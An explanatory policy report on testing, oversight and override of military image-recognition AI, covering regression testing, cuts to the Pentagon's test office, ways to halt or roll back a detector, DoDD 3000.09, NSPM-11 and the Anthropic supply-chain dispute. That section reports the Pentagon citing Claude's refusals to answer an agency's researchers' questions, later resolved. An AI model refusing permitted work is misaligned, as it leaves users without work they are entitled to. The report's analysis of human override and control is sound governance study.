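Engineers retrain most military recognition models and release new versions, rather than letting the models learn in the field. The National Academies committee considered regression testing necessary for each new version, to check that it still does what the old one did. Overall recall can rise even when a new version does worse in some conditions. Suppose the old version found 90 percent of 900 launchers on sand and 70 percent of 100 on snow, for an overall recall of 88 percent. The detector in the earlier example finds 95 percent on sand and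 40 percent on snow, so its overall recall would be 1.5 points higher, although it would miss twice as many launchers on snow.

A navy that updates its mine detectors every week cannot repeat a full sea trial every week, but it can run each new version on stored recordings, which takes only computing time. These recordings gradually become less useful as developers learn which versions do well on them. Suppose a company makes 20 versions of a model, all with a true recall of 80 percent and with independent errors, and tests them on the same 100 launchers. By luck alone, the best version will typically score about 87 percent. If the company submits that version with that score, the buyer will overestimate its recall.

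Keeping some of the test images secret from the company prevents this. White House guidance to US agencies already recommends doing so for independent evaluations, according to Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes*. The agencies should also test AI products before awarding a contract and monitor them afterwards. GAO found the agencies have struggled with both early testing and continuous evaluation, partly because AI systems differ so much.

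Testing has to continue after a system enters service, even when the model stays the same, because the opponent, the season and the sensors change. Drift monitors can detect that new images look different, but only a comparison with correct labels shows whether the detector has become worse. The budget therefore has to cover people who keep labelling new images. Three of the ten officials in GAO's survey said they did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment.

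### Accrediting imagery models and testing in the Air Force

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a pilot scheme in 2024 to accredit AI models that analyse imagery. The scheme evaluates models within a common framework, so that a unit can rely on an assessment from outside the development team instead of testing every model itself. A certificate would be more useful if it listed the sensors, regions and seasons tested than if it recorded only a pass, because an analyst could then judge whether to trust a detection in snow, for example.

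It is not publicly clear how many models the agency has accredited or what scores they needed. Biometric Update reports that agency officials working on Maven have since told GAO they found it hard to determine which rights to data and intellectual property the government needs to keep future contracts competitive. The same rights probably matter for testing. If a company does not share its training images, an outside tester cannot check whether any of the test images were among them.

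A National Academies committee found in 2023 that the Air Force had no standard, repeatable process for developing, testing and maintaining AI. Projects improvised their own tests, although most followed sound commercial practice. No single official below the Air Force's most senior leaders had the authority to change this, and the Pentagon's operational test office had not yet published formal AI guidance for the whole Defense Department. The committee recommended putting one general or senior civilian in charge.

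The test office closed part of the gap in December 2024 with a manual on testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It is unclear whether the Air Force ever gave one official the authority the committee had in mind. In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's general test policies with good practice in product development, such as involving testers early and testing repeatedly. The software policies came closer than most others but still fell short. A new software instruction from September 2026 calls for early test planning and connects operational evaluations to the automated systems that build and deliver software, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CIO Issues Accelerated Mission Software Policy*. This could make regression testing routine if the automated tests include images from the places where units will use the model.

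### Field early or test first?

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has argued that slow development is the greater danger. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* reports that he said in November 2025, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". He reasons that troops who wait years for a fully tested system have to fight without it in the meantime. In January 2026 he said that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment".

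The technical argument for early fielding is that no test range can reproduce the conditions of the next war, and models improve when engineers retrain them on images from real operations. The National Academies committee, which wanted much more testing, also wrote that applying the usual hardware requirements process to AI would cause unnecessary delays. It preferred frequent small updates with feedback from users. Project Maven worked this way. Its team searched the Pentagon's databases for needs the armed forces had already approved and linked commercial algorithms to them, instead of starting the long approval process again. When Russia invaded Ukraine, a rule requiring a complete winter test first would have kept the retrained models out of use during the weeks they were most needed.

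Those who favour testing first reply that users cannot make good decisions about a system if nobody has measured its limits. Owen Daniels, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Military Times (*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*, 2026) that responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI. He argued that service members must understand a system's operating boundaries before they can exercise judgement over it, which requires both rigorous testing and training.

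Much of the disagreement depends on which errors people will notice in use. In the example with 1,090 marked tiles, analysts can send the 1,000 false alarms back to the engineers to improve the next version, but not the ten launchers the system missed. Engineers can therefore learn a lot about precision from early use but very little about recall, unless someone also searches a sample of the unmarked area. The case for learning in use is good where a person checks each detection and a false alarm takes a few minutes to dismiss. It is much weaker for clearing a shipping lane, where a missed mine may go unnoticed until it explodes.

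Officials could allow some early use of a system by approving it only for conditions in which it has performed well. Hegseth took a step in this direction for counter-drone systems in September 2026. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials must issue interim or conditional approvals when testing indicates low or manageable risk, and that commanders should consider the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the system. One service must also accept another's test results for the same threat. Sharing results avoids duplicate work, but for recognition software it is safe only if the sensor, terrain and season also match.

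### The cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The US Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, which independently checks whether new weapons work under realistic conditions before troops receive them, has lost much of its staff. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to end its contractor support within seven days and cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30. He projected savings of $300 million a year. By September the number of posts had risen to 45.

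The number of programmes on the office's oversight list fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, after several years between 237 and 266. Some programmes left the list for ordinary reasons, such as completed tests or cancellation. But staff numbers fell faster, so programmes per civilian post rose from about two to nearly four. The comparison is rough because it leaves out military staff and mixes authorised posts with later staffing. Staff who oversee individual programmes told GAO's auditors that they had been given more of them, some in fields they did not know (*Weapon Systems Testing*, 2026). The end of one support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months.

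Software that reaches units through faster routes may get even less independent scrutiny. In February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of about 110 projects in the "middle tier" of acquisition, a process that skips some of the usual steps. The reorganisation also closed the directorate that handled emerging technologies, although new units for cyber and space gained staff.

GAO concluded that the cuts increase the risk of undocumented shortfalls in the weapons that troops receive, but it did not report a case of this happening. The cuts do not necessarily mean that recognition models now get less testing, because the armed services, the geospatial agency and the developers also run their own tests. However, these testers are closer to the programmes and may have more reason to want a model to pass.

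The office that promotes responsible AI across the Pentagon is also understaffed. It had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and by April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its 2022 plan, Military Times reports. A council meant to share testing experience and other good practice did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon agreed with GAO's recommendations to address the staffing problem and give the council a charter, but by 22 October it had done neither. Congress had also ordered the operational test office to report within 60 days on how its reorganisation affected testing, but had not received the report by May 2026.

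## Who can override, halt or withdraw a system, and how?

Some faults will get past any test, so people also need ways to correct or stop a recognition system in use. Official documents call this governability or controllability. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reprints the American governability principle of 2020. NATO adopted a similar principle in 2021 and has since confirmed that it also applies to autonomous systems that use AI. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 uses the word "controllability".

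| Document | Noticing a problem | Responding to it |
|---|---|---|
| US principles, 2020 | Ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences | Ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour |
| NATO principles, 2021 | The same, with appropriate interaction between people and machines | Ability to take steps such as disengaging or deactivating these systems |
| NSPM-11, 2026 | Ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes | Ability to take corrective action as needed |

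The NSPM-11 wording suits image analysis better in one respect. A launcher detector that misses launchers in snow may be working exactly as its developers built it, so users might not regard the misses as unintended behaviour. Monitoring its outcomes would reveal them if someone looks for the launchers it missed. But the memorandum does not mention switching a system off, and "as needed" does not specify who decides.

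None of the three texts names an official with the power to intervene, sets a time limit or mentions reports already based on a bad output. NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", which includes recovery from malfunctions and attacks, but the rest of the published text never uses the term. A classified annex may use it.

### Six ways to intervene

Switching off the whole system is one of several options, and often the most disruptive. The table shows one workable division of authority for a launcher detector.

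| Act | Who needs the authority | What should trigger it | What is lost meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject one output | The analyst who reviews it | Conflict with the original image or another sensor | A real launcher, if the analyst is wrong |
| Change the threshold | The shift leader, within limits agreed beforehand | A jump in false alarms, or misses found in a blind search | More launchers missed, or more time spent on false alarms |
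| Restrict the system to its operating envelope | The unit's intelligence chief | A log entry showing an unapproved camera, altitude, region or month | Automated search outside the envelope |
| Return to an earlier model | The technical manager for the whole system | Worse results than the old version on the same images | The new version's improvements |
| Switch to manual analysis | The head of the analysis centre, or the shift leader in an emergency | Suspected tampering, a failed feed or unexplained errors in many images | Most of the area searched |
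| Recall reports | The organisation that issued them | A confirmed error that others have used | Time, and temporarily any correct information in the same reports |

Rejections are more useful if the software counts them. Suppose analysts normally reject 5 of every 100 detections and one day reject 15 of 100. If the detections are independent, chance alone would produce 15 or more rejections on fewer than one day in 5,000, so the shift leader has good reason to look for a fault. The count is a poor warning if analysts have stopped checking carefully.

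A change of threshold also needs a visible entry in the log. In the earlier example with 100 launchers, moving from the middle threshold to the high one removed about 900 false detections but cut the number of launchers found from 90 to 70. An officer who compares the two maps without knowing about the change could report that 20 launchers have left.

Restoring an earlier model may help in one place and harm results in another. In the earlier example of an update that improved results on sand but worsened them on snow, the manager should restore the old version only for snowy regions. This requires a stored copy that still works with the current sensors and software. The Pentagon's software instruction of September 2026 requires teams to record the models, versions and main datasets they use to generate or test software, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software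 Development*. That rule concerns software development, and to find every output of a faulty detector, analysts would also need a record of which version produced each detection.

In the 18th Airborne Corps' test, searching 700 square kilometres took about 60 minutes with software and more than 320 without. If those times are for one analyst, 20 analysts working 12 hours each could search 240 such areas a day with the software and at most 45 without it. Switching entirely to manual analysis would therefore reduce coverage by about 80 percent. Switching only one region or sensor would reduce it far less.

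### Tracing and recalling one false detection

Suppose that at 06:10 on a Monday, version 14 of a detector labels a fuel truck at a depot as a missile launcher, and an analyst accepts the label. By noon the detection appears on the shared map, in a target database, in a summary written by a language model and in a report to an allied headquarters. At 15:00 a sharper image shows that the vehicle is a fuel truck.

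Correcting the map symbol would leave the other records untouched. A full recall has five steps:

1. The shift leader marks the detection as withdrawn and suspends any strike or mission that depends on it.
2. Software follows the detection's unique number to every record that uses it.
3. Analysts reassess each of those records without the detection.
4. The issuing organisation sends a correction to every recipient and asks for an acknowledgement.
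5. Engineers look for other errors with the same cause.

Reassessment is difficult because copies of one detection can look like separate evidence. Suppose an analyst at the allied headquarters began with a 1 percent chance that the depot held a launcher, or odds of 1 to 99. The detection multiplied those odds by 20 and an intercepted radio message multiplied them by 5. The analyst then took the language model's summary for another sighting and multiplied by 20 again:

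Odds = (1 ÷ 99) × 20 × 5 × 20 ≈ 20 to 1

The probability is 95 percent before the recall. If the recall removes the original detection but not the summary, the probability falls only to about 50 percent. If it removes both, only the radio message remains, and the probability falls to about 5 percent. The summary therefore has to include the number of the detection it is based on, or the software cannot find the summary.

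People can also copy the launcher onto a slide or a printed map, where no software can trace it. If the report went to 12 recipients and each has a 90 percent chance of acting on the correction that day, the chance that all of them do is 28 percent, so the sender needs to know which recipients have not replied. Marking the database entry as withdrawn is safer than deleting it, because the next import from another database could restore a deleted entry. A correction that stays in one tool does little good, as with the analyst's 2019 note about the school in Minab.

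The search for related errors can be fairly quick. If version 14 has reported 400 launchers since it entered service, checking each for five minutes takes 33 hours, or less than two hours if 20 analysts share the work. But a recall does not cover launchers that version 14 missed, because there is no record of them. To find those, the unit has to run the stored images through another model or search them by hand.

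### Does the US directive on autonomous weapons cover analysis software?

Directive 3000.09 requires that commanders and operators of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Several of its more practical rules would suit analysis software too. The operator's display must give clear feedback on the system's status and clear procedures for switching functions on and off. Before the military fields an autonomous weapon that needs senior approval, officials must verify that someone will monitor changes in its environment, data and use, and tests must have shown that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

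The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that are not weapon systems. The rules for a launcher detector therefore depend on where it runs.

| Where the detector runs | Does the directive apply? | Is special senior approval required? |
|---|---|---|
| In a weapon that can choose and attack targets without further human action | Yes | Usually, with exceptions such as some defensive systems |
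| In a weapon that shows possible targets to an operator, who chooses among them | Yes, as a semi-autonomous weapon | No |
| On an unarmed drone, or on a server that only sends detections to a map | Generally no | No |

The same network, with the same errors, could therefore fall under the directive in a missile but not in an analysis centre. The Maven Smart System is harder to classify, because a user can examine a detection and order a strike from the same screen. It is not publicly clear whether the Pentagon regards any part of it as a weapon system. Analysis software outside the directive is still subject to the 2020 principles and the law of war, but neither sets out a comparable procedure for approving it or switching it off.

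The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and it explains how to get such a weapon approved. In an urgent military need, the deputy secretary can waive the senior review. This is less strict than the account a Pentagon official gave in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

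NSPM-11 ordered an update of the directive by 3 September 2026, with a review every year after that. By early December there was no public report that the Pentagon had issued the update, so it is not known how it treats decision support. The January 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked in June how the new version of the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy would deal with the risks of targeting recommendations from decision support software. According to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), he also warned that opponents might manipulate hastily fielded systems to cause an incident, for example to get a host country to close its bases to US forces. Michael Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 revision as a Pentagon official, told NOTUS that he was less worried about the update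 because he trusts the military to insist on reliable weapons, but he thought Congress should write the human role in decisions about force into law.

Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. Clearer definitions would help with analysis software only if they also changed which systems the directive covers.

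A Senate bill would close part of the gap by forbidding the military to plan attacks with AI unless people exercise appropriate judgement, whether or not the AI is part of a weapon. The bill does not explain what that judgement would involve, so an analyst who clicks "accept" after two seconds might comply. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* shows that the House and Senate were still negotiating the final defence bill in November.

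### The April 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon had already changed its doctrine on choosing targets when Congress debated the directive. It approved the new version in April without announcing it, and the text is still not public. Bloomberg, which reviewed it, reports that a chapter on the future foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The doctrine says that in today's systems a person initiates the action, but that the speed of war and opponents' progress in AI may require completely autonomous systems.

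The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and it holds commanders responsible for following the law of war. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not provide them. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the Pentagon's AI does not select or strike targets by itself and that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That can be true of current practice even if the doctrine prepares for a different one.

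The change from requiring approval to allowing a veto matters most when reviewers run out of time. Suppose software proposes 1,000 actions a day, 50 of them mistaken. Reviewers have time to examine 300, chosen at random, and catch 80 percent of the mistakes among them. If every action needs their approval, 3 mistaken actions go ahead and the 700 unexamined proposals wait. If every action goes ahead unless a reviewer stops it, 38 mistaken actions go ahead, but so do 665 correct ones that would otherwise have waited.

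Human monitoring would be a sensible arrangement for requests to photograph a site again, where 38 mistakes a day might waste only some flying time, but a very bad one for strikes. The public account does not show whether the doctrine makes this distinction.

### Can a supplier switch the system off?

NSPM-11 also restricts companies' power over military software. Agencies must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can block the use of an AI system that forces depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, but can grant exceptions of up to a year.

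The rule concerns what a company is able to do, so a promise not to interfere may not be enough. A company that runs a model on its own servers can always turn it off. To comply, an agency would probably need its own copy of the model and the means to run it.

The same rule could delay a useful correction. Suppose a supplier discovers overnight that its latest update makes the system miss launchers in snow, but cannot restore the old version until an official approves. If the system analyses 300 images an hour and approval takes six hours, the faulty version will process another 1,800 images. An official on call could cut the delay to minutes, and contracts could require suppliers to report such faults at once. NSPM-11 allows both measures but does not require them.

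The memorandum followed the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over the language model Claude. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the technology was not yet reliable enough for such weapons and that people should make the final decision to use force. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for all lawful purposes.

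On 3 March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon feared that people could die if Anthropic's model, Claude, refused to cooperate during an operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the Pentagon cited as evidence Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's assertion that a possible operation would violate its terms of use. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after deployment.

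In August a federal court in California struck down one designation, finding that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly about AI policy. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The rulings differed partly because the designations rested on different laws. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the first law concerns sabotage by an "adversary" and the second interference by "any person". The majority in Washington did not require hostile intent, while the dissenting judge would have. Anthropic had challenged the Washington ruling by mid-November.

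The Pentagon worried that a tool might stop working when troops needed it, while Anthropic worried that the military might use the tool where it was unsafe or unacceptable. Evidence for one concern does not refute the other. Neither of Anthropic's two limits covered ordinary image analysis abroad, but an analysis centre that depended on Claude's summaries still had to replace Claude.

The ruling could affect other suppliers. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* notes that the government might use the law against domestic companies whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A detector that withholds its labels outside its operating envelope also restricts a function. It is probably safest for both sides if the supplier recommends the limits and a named military official sets them, with a record of every change.

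### What international proposals add

Most international proposals concern weapons. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, and the Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that a growing number of states and non-governmental organisations want regulation or a ban. The International Committee of the Red Cross proposed in 2021 that states ban some autonomous weapons and require that humans supervise the rest and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time. Such a rule would not apply to a detector that only places symbols on a map. The committee has argued separately that decision support software should assist human judgement about the use of force without replacing it.

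The US-led 2023 political declaration on military AI has a broader scope that includes decision support. It calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour, and for training that reduces automation bias. Dozens of states have endorsed it, but it is not legally binding.

After President Trump met President Xi in November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, Voice of America reported. That would cover a commander who acts on analysis by software. But no written statement released after the talks contained the agreement, and "involved" could mean anything from studying the image to pressing a button.

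### Does override slow a force down too much?

Those who want faster use of AI can fairly object that every halt has drawbacks. A launcher may drive away while a unit restores an older model, and the alarms that trigger a halt are often false. If a drift monitor with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent per check ran once an hour, and each alarm stopped the system for two hours, false alarms would keep the system off about 2 percent of the time. If the monitor ran once a minute, they would keep it off more than half the time.

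This is a good argument against automatic shutdowns but a weaker one against smaller steps. An alarm could first mark the affected region as doubtful and send a sample of images to an analyst while the rest of the system keeps running. Commanders could also decide in advance who may restrict or roll back a model, so that no one has to find a senior officer at night to approve it.

An override nobody has practised may not work at all. Suppose it needs an alarm, an official who answers the phone, a stored model that starts and users who see the correction. If each has an independent 90 percent chance of working, all four will work only about 66 percent of the time. Monitoring is already a weak point. KJZZ reports that six of the ten officials in GAO's survey said their teams had identified risks in operational use, but three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring their project.

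A four-hour drill once a month takes less than 1 percent of an analysis centre's time. Staff could restore the previous model, search one area by hand and recall a planted false detection, while keeping that detection from anyone who could order a strike. Timing each step would show commanders how long an override takes. Without these measurements, neither people who fear delay nor people who rely on the override know how long it takes.
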